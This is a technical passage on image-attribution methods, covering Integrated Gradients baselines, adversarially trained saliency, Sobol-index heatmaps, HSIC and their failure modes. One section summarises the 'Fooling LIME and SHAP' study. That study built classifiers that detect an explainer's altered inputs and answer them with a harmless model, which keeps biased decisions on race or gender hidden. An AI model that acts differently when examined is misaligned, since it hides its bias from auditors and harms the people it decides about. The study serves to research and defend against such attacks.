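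The problem with Integrated Gradients is the choice of baseline. Zero means black when pixels run from 0 to 1 and white when they run from −1 to 0, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. Shifting the baseline along with the input restores the original map, whatever pattern was added. Shifting the baseline also preserves occlusion and Sobol heatmaps, because every masked image then shifts by the same amount and the network returns the same outputs. Gradient times input can't be fixed this way, because its reference point is always zero. Normalising the data before computing the map would undo these shifts, but Kindermans and colleagues note that it cannot guarantee reliability under every transformation.

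### A network that behaves differently when tested

Someone who controls the network can tamper with its explanations more directly. As an earlier section showed, adding the same function to every logit can change gradient maps without changing any probability. This doesn't affect black-box methods that explain probabilities, but those methods have another weakness because they rely on the network's responses to altered inputs.

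Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this weakness. SHAP, like LIME, estimates each feature's contribution from the model's outputs on altered inputs, but it chooses the weights using game theory. Their attack combines a biased model $f$ with a harmless-looking model $\psi$:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

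A separate classifier, trained to recognise altered inputs, routes each input to one of two models. Real people get the biased model's decisions, while the explanation method's altered inputs mostly go to the harmless model.

They tested the attack on three datasets, covering criminal defendants, crime in local communities and applicants for credit. The biased model decided purely by race in two datasets and by gender in the third, while the harmless model used an unrelated feature. With LIME, the unrelated feature replaced the sensitive one as the most important in 100% of test cases for two datasets and 91% for the third, and the combined model still made the same decision as the biased model every time. The attack on SHAP displaced the sensitive feature in 84% to 100% of cases, but the combined model agreed with the biased one on only 75% to 91% of real decisions, so hiding the bias from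 SHAP changed up to a quarter of them.

The experiments did not involve images, but a network should easily be able to tell a photograph with grey patches from an ordinary one. Because the Sobol method calculates its scores from masked copies, a network could classify intact photographs by their background and switch to the object whenever it receives a masked image. The heatmap would then highlight the object, which determines the network's output on masked images, instead of the background it used to classify the original photograph. Fel and colleagues concede that their method is open to attacks that hide a model's behaviour, and call this an unsolved problem for attribution methods.

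The deception is harder when the explainer's altered inputs look more like real data. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes a defence that detects such attacks and reduces their effect on the explanations. It worked better for SHAP than for LIME, because SHAP's altered inputs are more realistic.

### Training networks to have steadier maps

Unlike smoothing, which changes how a program computes the map, adversarial training changes the network. At each step, it searches for the small alteration to a training image that most increases the error, then adjusts the weights to resist it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. A further version also blurred the activation grids after an early layer, mixed the blurred channels and added the result to the original activations.

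The table shows their results for plain gradients. Each cell lists the values for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Measure | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9, 79.9, 80.3 | 90.9, 80.5, 80.8 | 96.3, 70.8, 66.6 |
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 |
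| Instability relative to output | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, with fewer pixels holding most of the importance. The maps also changed less when random noise was added to the image, and smoothing helped further. But they became less stable relative to the network's output, as measured by the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the logits. This ratio may have risen partly because adversarial training makes logits respond less to small alterations, which shrinks the denominator. Smoothing undid much of the rise on two datasets but almost none on CIFAR-10.

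Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a theory of the sparser maps. Adversarial training usually lets every pixel change by up to $\epsilon$. The worst alteration moves each pixel in the direction of its slope, so for a small $\epsilon$ it changes the score by about

$$\epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

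Resisting such alterations therefore means keeping the sum of the absolute slopes small, which favours using a few pixels over many. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 0.8 in another, and a linear score must differ by 1 between them. Using only the stronger pixel requires a slope of 1, while using both pixels, with slopes of 0.61 and 0.49, gives a sum of 1.10. Keeping the sum small favours dropping the weaker pixel, even though it contains real evidence about the class.

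Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer and two classes, as the data and the network grow and $\epsilon$ shrinks. Their training objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses. They also found sparser gradients in adversarially trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A measure that ignores the gradient's overall size showed the same trend, so smaller gradients alone do not explain it. As the theory predicts, sparsity did not increase when they limited the total size of the alteration instead of the change to each pixel.

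Cleaner maps may not be more faithful. Bhusal and colleagues also scored faithfulness with a pixel-removal test, where higher is better. For plain gradients, adversarial training made little difference. The score fell from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion MNIST, rose from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 0.13 on ImageNette. Smoothing clearly helped only on ImageNette, where the score reached 0.19. For Integrated Gradients, adversarial training raised the score on two datasets and lowered it slightly on the third. Shah and colleagues' earlier experiment is stronger evidence that adversarial training improves faithfulness, since large gradients identified useful pixels much more reliably in networks trained to resist altered images.

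In a study by Bhusal and colleagues, 65 graduate students trusted a network's classifications more when they saw cleaner maps. Their average trust rating was 2.02 out of 5 for ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing added. Some praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better, which is a judgement of how plausible the maps look.

Even if the new maps are more faithful, they describe a different network. If adversarial training makes a classifier stop using a weak but informative pixel, a map that leaves the pixel dark is correct for the new classifier but wrong for the original. On ImageNette, the adversarially trained classifier was also less accurate than the original, by about 26 percentage points without smoothing and 30 points with it.

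## How Sobol indices are computed and turned into a heatmap

A Sobol heatmap is computed from the class scores of many randomly masked copies of a photograph, without using gradients. The mathematics is much older than its use on images. *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol', 1990; English translation 1993) showed how to split a function of many variables into parts that depend on one variable, two variables and so on, and gave an algorithm for estimating how much each variable matters. *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models* (Homma and Saltelli, 1996) added the index that most Sobol heatmaps now show, which also includes a variable's interactions with all the others.

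### Splitting the variance of a score

Let $M_i$ be the mask value of region $i$, from 0 for hidden to 1 for fully visible. The photograph, the baseline and the network stay fixed, so the class score depends only on the mask values. The decomposition writes it as a sum:

$$f(M_1,\dots,M_d) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(M_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(M_i,M_j) + \dots + f_{12\dots d}(M_1,\dots,M_d)$$

Here $f_0$ is the average score over all masks. The term $f_i$ is the amount by which the average score moves when $M_i$ takes a particular value and all other regions keep varying. The term $f_{ij}$ is the joint effect of two regions beyond their separate effects, and the later terms do the same for larger groups. Each term has to average to zero over each of its own variables. This makes the split unique and the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

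$$\text{Var}(f) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{12\dots d}$$

The variances add up like this only if the variables are independent. The mask values are independent because the program chooses each one without regard to the others, unlike the pixels of a photograph, where neighbours tend to look alike. The classical method also needs a model that the analyst can run on any chosen input (Vannucci, 2026, *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*), and a trained image classifier meets this requirement.

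Suppose a network recognises a bicycle only when it sees both wheels, so that the score is $f = M_1 M_2$, and both mask values vary uniformly between 0 and 1. The average score is 1/4, and the rest of the function splits into three parts:

| Part | Formula | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wheel alone | $\frac{1}{2}(M_1 - \frac{1}{2})$ | 3/144 | 3/7 |
| Second wheel alone | $\frac{1}{2}(M_2 - \frac{1}{2})$ | 3/144 | 3/7 |
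| Interaction | $(M_1 - \frac{1}{2})(M_2 - \frac{1}{2})$ | 1/144 | 1/7 |

The total variance is 7/144. The first-order Sobol index of a region is the share that it causes alone, here 3/7. The total Sobol index adds every interaction that involves the region, which makes 4/7 for each wheel. In general,

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid M_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(f)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(f \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\text{Var}(f)}$$

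where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the mask values except the one for region $i$. As Vannucci explains, $S_i$ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone fixed $M_i$, and $T_i$ is the share that would remain if someone fixed everything else. The second formula gives 4/7 directly for the bicycle. With $M_2$ fixed, the score varies with $M_1$ by $M_2^2/12$, which averages 1/36, and 1/36 divided by 7/144 is 4/7.

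The two total indices add up to 8/7 because both include the interaction between the wheels. Unlike Integrated Gradients, a heatmap of total indices therefore doesn't divide the score among the regions. The shares are also the same as for the earlier score $a + b - ab$, where either region was enough, so the indices don't show whether a network needs both regions or only one.

A first-order index can miss most of a region's importance. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol', 2001) gives the example of a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. Each element's own index may be small while the index for their interaction is large, which indicates that compounds containing both elements matter.

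A low total index is more conclusive. If it is zero, the score does not depend on the region for any mask. If it is small, Sobol' proves that fixing the region's mask at a random value usually adds little error. With a probability of at least one half, the mean squared error is less than three times the total index, as a share of the score's variance. For a total index of 0.01, that is less than 3%. But the guarantee concerns a random value, so completely hiding the region could still have a larger effect.

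### How much do image regions interact?

Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, measured interactions in three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They relied on a result by the statistician Art Owen, who proved that the total indices add up to the average number of variables in an interaction, with each interaction weighted by its share of the variance. In the bicycle example, 6/7 of the variance comes from single wheels and 1/7 from the pair, and

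$$\tfrac{6}{7} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{7} \cdot 2 = \tfrac{8}{7}$$

The average was 2.97 for LeNet-5, a small early design, compared with 5.55 for DenseNet-121 and 7.91 for ResNet-101, both much deeper networks. Hahn and colleagues varied the images across the dataset instead of masking a single photograph. Because pixels are correlated, they also used uncorrelated combinations of pixels as the variables. Their figures therefore don't apply directly to a Sobol heatmap, but they suggest that first-order indices alone would miss a lot in a deep classifier.

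Replacing one pixel at a time with the pixel at the same position in another image also produced heatmaps, which describe a network's behaviour over the whole dataset. All three networks depended mostly on the centre of the picture, where CIFAR-10 images usually show the object, and LeNet-5 had the widest border of pixels with almost no importance.

### Estimating the indices from two sets of masks

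Computing Sobol indices directly from their definitions is slow because it takes two nested loops. For each value of one mask variable, a program averages the score over many values of all the others, then repeats this for every region. Sobol' considers the faster algorithm in his 1990 paper to be the paper's main breakthrough, and the definition of the indices fairly obvious by comparison.

Fel and colleagues use the Jansen estimator, which relies on the fact that the variance of a quantity equals half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. A program can therefore find the total index of region $i$ by keeping all the other mask values, drawing a new value for $M_i$ and measuring how much the score changes.

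The program starts with two tables of random mask values, $A$ and $B$. Each has $N$ rows, and each row is a complete mask. For every region $i$, it then makes a table $C^{(i)}$ by copying $A$ and replacing column $i$ with the same column from $B$. If $\hat{V}$ is the variance of the scores for the masks in $A$, the estimates are

$$\hat{T}_i = \frac{1}{2N\hat{V}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left( f(A_j) - f(C^{(i)}_j) \right)^2, \qquad \hat{S}_i = 1 - \frac{1}{2N\hat{V}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left( f(B_j) - f(C^{(i)}_j) \right)^2$$

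The formula for the total index uses pairs of masks that differ only in region $i$. The formula for the first-order index uses pairs that agree only in region $i$, so if that region alone determined the score, the two scores in each pair would be equal and the index would be 1.

One row of the bicycle example shows how the calculation works.

| Mask | First wheel | Second wheel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
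| $A$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| $B$ | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| $C^{(1)}$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| $C^{(2)}$ | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

For the first wheel, the score changes by 0.30, and half the square of that is 0.045. Dividing by the true variance of 7/144 gives 0.93. The same steps give 1.05 for the second wheel. Both are far from the correct value of 0.57, so the program has to average over many rows.

Sobol' compared the Jansen formula, which squares the differences between scores, with his older formula, which multiplies scores together. He proved that the terms of the Jansen formula vary no more than those of the older one when estimating a total index, and no less when estimating a first-order index. The Jansen formula is therefore a sensible choice for heatmaps of total indices.

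### From photograph to heatmap

With their default settings, Fel and colleagues compute a heatmap as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into a grid of 11 by 11 squares, which gives $d = 121$ regions. In an image 224 pixels wide, each square is about 20 pixels across.
2. Fill tables $A$ and $B$ with mask values between 0 and 1, using $N = 32$ rows and 121 columns.
3. Swap columns to make the 121 tables $C^{(1)}$ to $C^{(121)}$, each with 32 rows.
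4. Enlarge every mask to the size of the photograph, with one value throughout each square, and use it to fade the photograph towards the baseline.
5. Run the network on every faded copy and record the class score.
6. Calculate the 121 total indices.
7. Enlarge the 11 by 11 grid of indices to the size of the photograph, blending smoothly between neighbouring squares.

There are 123 tables of 32 masks, so the number of forward passes is

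$$N(d + 2) = 32 \times 123 = 3{,}936$$

Only the first-order formula uses the scores for table $B$, so a program that needs only total indices could skip 32 of these passes. Almost all the passes come from the column swaps, which is why the method uses squares instead of single pixels. Treating each of the 50,176 pixels as its own region would take about 1.6 million passes.

The method estimates each total index from 32 squared differences and the variance from only 32 scores. An error in the variance does not change the ranking because it scales every index by the same factor. The blending in the last step produces the smooth blobs in the finished heatmap, but the method has no information about detail finer than a square.

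Fel and colleagues take the mask values from a Sobol sequence, a fixed list of points that covers the range of possible masks more evenly than random points do. Sobol', who devised both the sequences and the indices, reports that estimates usually get close to the true values sooner with such sequences than with random points.

The Sobol method also differs from RISE and LIME by fading regions to varying degrees instead of switching them fully on or off. Fel and colleagues argue that continuous masks explore the network's responses more finely. Their method can also use on-off masks, or varying blur instead of fading. They give a class probability as an example of the score to explain, but their appendix defines the score as the logit, so anyone repeating the work should check which one the code uses.

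They describe the first-order index as an approximation of occlusion because both consider one region at a time. The resemblance is loose, because occlusion leaves the other regions fully visible, while the first-order index averages over random fading of those regions. In their experiments, heatmaps of total indices did better on the deletion test than those of first-order indices for all four networks.

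### Adding a sign

A variance can't be negative, so a Sobol heatmap doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the class score. Suppose a photograph contains a dog and a cat, and the score for "dog" is $M_{\text{dog}} - M_{\text{cat}}$. Each animal has a total index of 1/2, although the cat lowers the score.

Fel and colleagues therefore offer a signed variant, which takes the sign from occlusion:

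$$\hat{T}^{\Delta}_i = \hat{T}_i \times \text{sign}\big( f(x) - f(x \text{ with region } i \text{ hidden}) \big)$$

Hiding the dog lowers the score and hiding the cat raises it, so the signed index is 1/2 for the dog and −1/2 for the cat. The extra occlusion runs raised the average time per image from 6.38 to 6.72 seconds.

The variant also brings back occlusion's weakness with duplicated evidence. If either of two regions is enough on its own, hiding one doesn't change the score, so the sign and the signed index are both zero, although the total index is 4/7. In a real network the difference would rarely be exactly zero, but a tiny, perhaps accidental change in the score could decide the sign of a large index.

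### Results on the Pointing Game

The Pointing Game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel of a heatmap lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Fel and colleagues ran it on Pascal VOC and MS COCO, two collections of everyday photographs that often contain several kinds of object. The table gives the percentage of hits, first for all images and then for a subset of difficult ones.

| Images and network | Centre of the image | Gradient saliency | Grad-CAM | RISE | Sobol | Sobol, signed |
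|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, VGG16, all | 69.6 | 76.3 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 89.8 |
| VOC, VGG16, difficult | 42.4 | 56.9 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| VOC, ResNet50, all | 69.6 | 72.3 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 86.7 |
| VOC, ResNet50, difficult | 42.4 | 56.8 | 82.3 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 73.0 |
| COCO, VGG16, all | 27.8 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| COCO, VGG16, difficult | 19.5 | 31.4 | 49.0 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
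| COCO, ResNet50, all | 27.8 | 35.0 | 57.3 | 54.7 | 57.3 | 57.5 |
| COCO, ResNet50, difficult | 19.5 | 29.4 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 52.7 | 53.1 |

The unsigned Sobol method beat RISE in every row with about half as many forward passes, although its lead on VOC with VGG16 was less than one point. It beat plain saliency by a wide margin. Saliency did only slightly better than always pointing at the image centre over all VOC images with ResNet50.

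The Sobol method and Grad-CAM score much closer together, within about two points of each other in every row, and Grad-CAM is about 400 times as fast. On this test, the Sobol method's main advantage is that it works without access to the inside of the network.

Fel and colleagues recommend the signed variant for photographs with several kinds of object, because fading another object may cause more variation than fading the one being explained. Results for three of the four combinations of network and dataset support this advice, but on VOC with ResNet50, adding the sign lowered the hit rate from 89.6% to 86.7%, and from 80.2% to 73.0% on the difficult images. On ImageNet, where most photographs show one object, they found the unsigned version more faithful.

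The test measures plausibility. As Fel and colleagues note, it penalises a heatmap that correctly shows a network relying on something outside the box, including when the network has made a mistake, which is when a person most needs an explanation.

### How many passes are enough?

Two runs with different masks give slightly different heatmaps. To see how quickly the differences shrink with more forward passes, Fel and colleagues used the image classifier EfficientNet to compute a reference map for each of 500 ImageNet photographs with 10,000 passes, then measured its rank correlation with maps from fewer passes.

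| Forward passes | Sobol | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 7,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Each method had its own reference map, so the test measures each method's stability. A method that settled quickly on a wrong map would also score well. RISE's low figures mean that even its 10,000-pass maps were probably still noisy.

The sampling may also have favoured the Sobol method. A Sobol sequence always begins with the same points, so if every run started from the beginning, the 7,000-pass map shared most of its masked images with the reference. Separate RISE runs would share almost none, because RISE draws its masks at random.

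The test used a 7 by 7 grid, the size recommended for RISE. Each row of masks takes 51 passes on this grid, so 1,000 passes cover about 20 rows. On the default 11 by 11 grid, 1,000 passes cover only 8 rows. The default of 32 rows would take 1,632 passes on the 7 by 7 grid, which suggests a correlation between 0.80 and 0.97, though the 11 by 11 grid also has more regions to rank. The default seems sufficient for practical use by at least one measure, since deletion scores for ResNet50 stopped improving after about 2,500 passes, which is fewer than the default uses.

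### A cheaper measure of dependence

In the Sobol method, each masked image from table $C^{(i)}$ provides information only about region $i$. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) instead uses every masked image for every region. Its statistic, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), measures how strongly the class score depends on whether a region is visible.

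Their masks either keep a square or black it out, with equal probability. The program compares pairs of masked images and gives each pair a similarity $\ell$, which is high when the two class scores are close. For such masks, the HSIC of region $i$ simplifies to

$$\text{HSIC}_i = \tfrac{1}{4} \Big( \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \text{region } i \text{ in the same state}] - \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \text{region } i \text{ in different states}] \Big)$$

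If the region has no effect, pairs that treat it alike have scores no more similar than other pairs, and the result is zero.

HSIC needs $p$ forward passes for its error to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p}$, while the Sobol method needs $p(d+2)$. On a 7 by 7 grid, where $d = 49$, the Sobol method therefore needs 51 times as many passes. But the two errors concern different quantities, so this doesn't mean that HSIC produces a map of the same quality with 51 times fewer passes. Novello and colleagues used 764 passes for a fast version of HSIC and 1,536 for a more accurate one. On ResNet50, these took 0.96 and 1.67 seconds per image, compared with 5.25 for Sobol and 8.43 for RISE. HSIC also converged much faster than Sobol and RISE in a test on 100 photographs that compared each method's maps with its own 13,000-pass map.

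HSIC achieves this saving but can miss regions that matter only in combination. Suppose the score is 1 if exactly one of two regions is visible and 0 otherwise. Each region then has a total Sobol index of 1, but its HSIC is zero because the score is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not that region is visible. Novello and colleagues construct a similar example and address the problem by also computing HSIC for pairs of regions and subtracting the separate effects.

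These pair scores show which regions interact, whereas a total Sobol index shows only that a region interacts with something. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single square, which covered an eye and part of the forehead, scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues chose this photograph as an illustration and note that not every image has significant interactions. They found no significant benefit in adding the interactions into a total score for each region, as the Sobol method does.

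### Where gradients and Sobol indices meet

Gradient methods and the Sobol method look unrelated, but some of them examine the same function in different places. Write the class score as a function of the mask:

$$g(m) = f\big(m \cdot x + (1-m) \cdot b\big)$$

By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ with respect to one mask value, taken at the full photograph where every mask value is 1, is

$$\left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial m_i}\right|_{m=1} = \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{region } i} (x_p - b_p)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}$$

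where $p$ runs over the pixels of the region in all three colours. This is the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, summed over the region. With a baseline of zero, it is gradient times input. Integrated Gradients averages the same slope over all the masks that fade the whole picture evenly, so the sum of its values over a region is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial m_i}(t, t, \dots, t)\, dt$$

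The possible masks for two regions form a square. Gradient times input uses the gradient at one corner, Integrated Gradients averages gradients along the diagonal leading to that corner, and the Sobol method samples masks from the whole square. The table gives each region's value under the two scores used earlier. The first two rows are changes in score, while the third is a share of variance.

| Measure | Both regions needed, $M_1 M_2$ | Either region enough, $a + b - ab$ |
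|---|---|---|
| Slope at the full photograph | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total Sobol index | 4/7 | 4/7 |

A plain saliency map fits this description less well because it omits the factor $x_p - b_p$ and takes absolute values. So it can give a high score to a pixel that already equals the baseline, even though fading leaves that pixel unchanged.

Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, proved a more general connection. If the mask values vary uniformly between 0 and 1, then

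$$T_i \le \frac{1}{\pi^2\, \text{Var}(g)}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( \frac{\partial g}{\partial m_i} \right)^2 \right]$$

where the average covers all masks. The proof collects every term of the decomposition that involves $m_i$ into one function $u$. This function averages to zero as $m_i$ varies and has the same slope as $g$ in that direction. A function that averages to zero can't become large without being steep somewhere, and a classical inequality makes this precise:

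$$\int_0^1 u^2 \, dm_i \le \frac{1}{\pi^2} \int_0^1 \left( \frac{\partial u}{\partial m_i} \right)^2 dm_i$$

Averaging both sides over the other mask values and dividing by the total variance gives an upper bound on the total index. In the bicycle example, the average squared slope is 1/3 and the bound is 0.69, compared with a true total index of 0.57.

Later work extends the bound to inputs that are not uniformly distributed. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (2012) covers a broad family of probability distributions, and *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) lets slopes in some parts of an input's range count more than slopes in others. These results would be useful for masks that usually fade regions only slightly. They don't help with masks that switch regions on or off, because a switch has no slope.

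Someone with access to the network's gradients can use the bound to find unimportant regions with little computation. One backward pass gives the slopes for all 121 squares, so 32 masked images need 32 forward and 32 backward passes instead of 3,936 forward passes. The average over so few masks would only be an estimate. The calculation resembles SmoothGrad, but it uses random fading instead of random noise and squares the slopes.

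The slope at the full photograph alone does not give such a bound. In the example where either region is enough, that slope is zero, although the total index is 4/7. The average therefore has to include masks far from the original picture.

A large average slope doesn't show that a region is important, either. The wave $0.01 \sin(1000x)$, used earlier to explain noisy gradients, has an average squared slope of about 50 but a variance of only about 0.00005. Sobol' and Kucherenko give a milder example with four variables. The total indices are 0.289 for each of the first two variables and 0.237 for each of the other two, but the average squared slopes are 1.22, 3.26, 1.0 and 1.0. Judged by average squared slope, the second variable would seem more important than the other three combined, although it is exactly as important as the first.

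## Where Sobol heatmaps mislead

A Sobol heatmap doesn't show whether a region raised or lowered the class score, or how regions worked together. The formula for the index leaves this information out, so using more masks won't recover it. Other faults come from the masks themselves, and experiments have shown some of these.

### A map without a direction

In the earlier dog-and-cat example, the score $M_{\text{dog}} - M_{\text{cat}}$ gave each animal a total index of 1/2, although one raises the score and the other lowers it. It follows that a network with only two classes has the same Sobol heatmap for both. If the probability of "dog" is $p$, the probability of "cat" is $1-p$, and the estimator uses only squared differences:

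$$\big( (1-p(A)) - (1-p(C)) \big)^2 = \big( p(A) - p(C) \big)^2$$

Suppose a network sorts scans into malignant and benign, with two probabilities that sum to one. Masking part of a scan changes these probabilities by equal and opposite amounts, so the variance due to each region and the total variance are the same for both classes. With the same masks, the two Sobol heatmaps therefore match exactly. A doctor who asks for the evidence for "malignant" and then for "benign" gets the same map twice, and it highlights both kinds of evidence in the same way. Maps of the two logits can still differ, because one logit does not determine the other.

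The signed variant uses occlusion to assign each region a sign. Fel and colleagues tested it on text as well as images. They removed words from film reviews in order of attributed importance and tracked the classifier's score, so a lower result is better. Adding the sign lowered the result from 0.662 to 0.598 for BERT, a pretrained language model, and from 0.523 to 0.461 for a smaller recurrent network. This makes sense for reviews that mix praise and complaints, since an unsigned ranking may remove a word that was lowering the score.

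On ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one object, adding the sign worsened the equivalent score for all four networks. EfficientNet's score rose from 0.104 to 0.147, worse than the 0.124 from removing pixels at random. This may be partly because the signs came from occlusion, which alone scored 0.252 on EfficientNet, about twice as bad as random removal.

### Both regions or either one

The earlier scores $M_1 M_2$ and $M_1 + M_2 - M_1 M_2$ had the same Sobol indices, although the first needs both regions and the second needs only one. Suppose that one network has the score $\min(M_1, M_2)$, which needs both regions, and another has the score $\max(M_1, M_2)$, which needs only one. If the mask values vary uniformly between 0 and 1, these two networks also have the same Sobol indices.

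For the first network, the average score when $M_1 = m$ is $m - m^2/2$. The variance of this average is 1/45 and the variance of the score is 1/18, so the first-order index is 18/45, or 0.4. The two regions acting alone account for 0.8 of the variance, which leaves 0.2 for their interaction. The second network has the same variances and indices.

| Quantity | Both needed, $\min(M_1, M_2)$ | Either suffices, $\max(M_1, M_2)$ |
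|---|---|---|
| First-order index of each region | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Interaction | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total index of each region | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fall in score when one region is hidden | 1 | 0 |
| Signed total index of each region | 0.6 | 0 |

The match is no accident, because

$$\max(M_1, M_2) = 1 - \min(1 - M_1,\, 1 - M_2)$$

A network that needs all of an animal's ears, eyes and tail has the same Sobol indices as one that needs any one of them. Replacing every mask value with 1 minus itself and subtracting the score from 1 turns the first network's score into the second's. The first step leaves a uniform distribution unchanged, and the second leaves the score's variance unchanged. The same argument works for any number of regions.

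A gap between a region's first-order and total Sobol indices shows that the region interacts with others, but not how or with which ones. Fel and colleagues compare maps of the two indices for a photograph of a lynx and conclude that its ear tips are important only if an eye is present. But the same gap would appear if the network used the ear tips as a substitute when it could not see an eye, and the gap doesn't identify the eye as the other region involved.

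The signed variant does tell the two networks apart, but only through its weakness with duplicated evidence, which leaves the second network's map blank.

### Small changes that look large

Dividing by the total variance removes the scale of the score. Consider two photographs whose dog probabilities under masking are

$$0.05 + 0.9 \min(M_1, M_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.990 + 0.001 \min(M_1, M_2)$$

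Masking can almost eliminate the network's predicted probability for the first photograph but barely affects it for the second. Yet each region has a total Sobol index of 0.6 in both photographs, so their heatmaps are identical.

Most heatmaps lose their scale when a program stretches the colours to a fixed range, but a Sobol index has no scale even before that, because it is a share of the total variance. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) distinguishes the variance that a group of inputs explains from that variance as a share of the total. Fel kept only the share in the thesis version of the Sobol method. The program already estimates the total variance, so it could restore the scale simply by printing the square root, the standard deviation, beside the map. For the two photographs above, the standard deviations are 0.21 and 0.0002.

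If the score doesn't change, the total variance is zero and the indices are undefined. The short program that Fel and colleagues published divides by the estimated variance without checking whether it is zero.

RISE, the black-box method that averages random masks, has a similar problem. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, found that 7.4% of RISE maps had a correlation above 0.8 with the plain average of all the masks. This generally happened when the class probability stayed about the same whichever part they masked, for example because the object filled the picture. RISE then gave nearly the same map for every such photograph, so someone who looked at several would notice the repetition. Sobol maps lack this warning sign because they display whatever small variation remains as though it were large.

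Sobol indices also exaggerate the differences between regions, because variance squares the size of each effect. If two regions act separately and one has three times the effect of the other, their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. Weak evidence can therefore be hard to see on the map. Taking the square root of each index restores the three-to-one ratio in this case, but not in general when regions interact.

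### Regions that match the baseline

Like Integrated Gradients, Sobol heatmaps miss regions that match the baseline. Such a region has a total index of exactly zero, however much the network depends on it. Sobol heatmaps also understate the importance of regions that only resemble the baseline. If the network's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, halving a region's contrast with the baseline divides the variance it contributes to the score by four.

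*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) describes the same fault in tests that judge heatmaps by masking pixels with a fixed value. If that value is grey, masking a grey region changes nothing, so the test underestimates the region's importance. A Sobol map with the same baseline would underestimate the same regions and could still do well on the test.

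### The masks decide what matters

The distribution of the masks can change a result as much as the baseline can. Words can't fade like pixels, so for the film reviews Fel and colleagues used masks that either kept or removed each word. Their default masks kept half the words on average. They then varied this share for the signed method on BERT and repeated the word-removal test:

| Method | Words kept on average | Result (lower is better) |
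|---|---|---|
| Sobol, signed | 50% | 0.598 |
| Sobol, signed | 90% | 0.553 |
| Sobol, signed | 95% | 0.527 |
| Occlusion | All but one | 0.531 |

According to Fel and colleagues, this happens because removing half of a review often removes the words that support the decision. With 95% of the words kept, a 20-word text loses one word on average, so the method closely resembles occlusion. The table therefore shows the Sobol method improving as it loses its main difference from occlusion. The test may favour removing few words, since it starts from the complete text and removes at most 20. The gap between 0.527 and 0.531 is too small to show that either method is better.

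Any importance measure based on variance depends on the distribution of the inputs in this way. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) illustrates this with measles. About 3% of immunised people catch it if exposed. The paper assumes that 90% of exposed people who are not immunised catch it, and that nobody catches it without exposure. If exposure and immunisation are independent, and 5% of people are exposed and 5% are immunised, the total Sobol index is 0.998 for exposure and 0.05 for immunisation. If both figures are 95%, the indices are 0.06 for exposure and 0.99 for immunisation, although the risk for each kind of person is the same.

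In a heatmap, the masks play the part of the population. They can even settle whether the map hides the logic of the decision. With on-off masks that keep each region half the time, a network that needs both regions and one that needs either have the same indices again, one third for first-order and two thirds for total. If the masks keep each region 95% of the time, the results separate:

| Masks keep each region 95% of the time | Both needed | Either suffices |
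|---|---|---|
| First-order index of each region | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Total index of each region | 0.51 | 0.95 |

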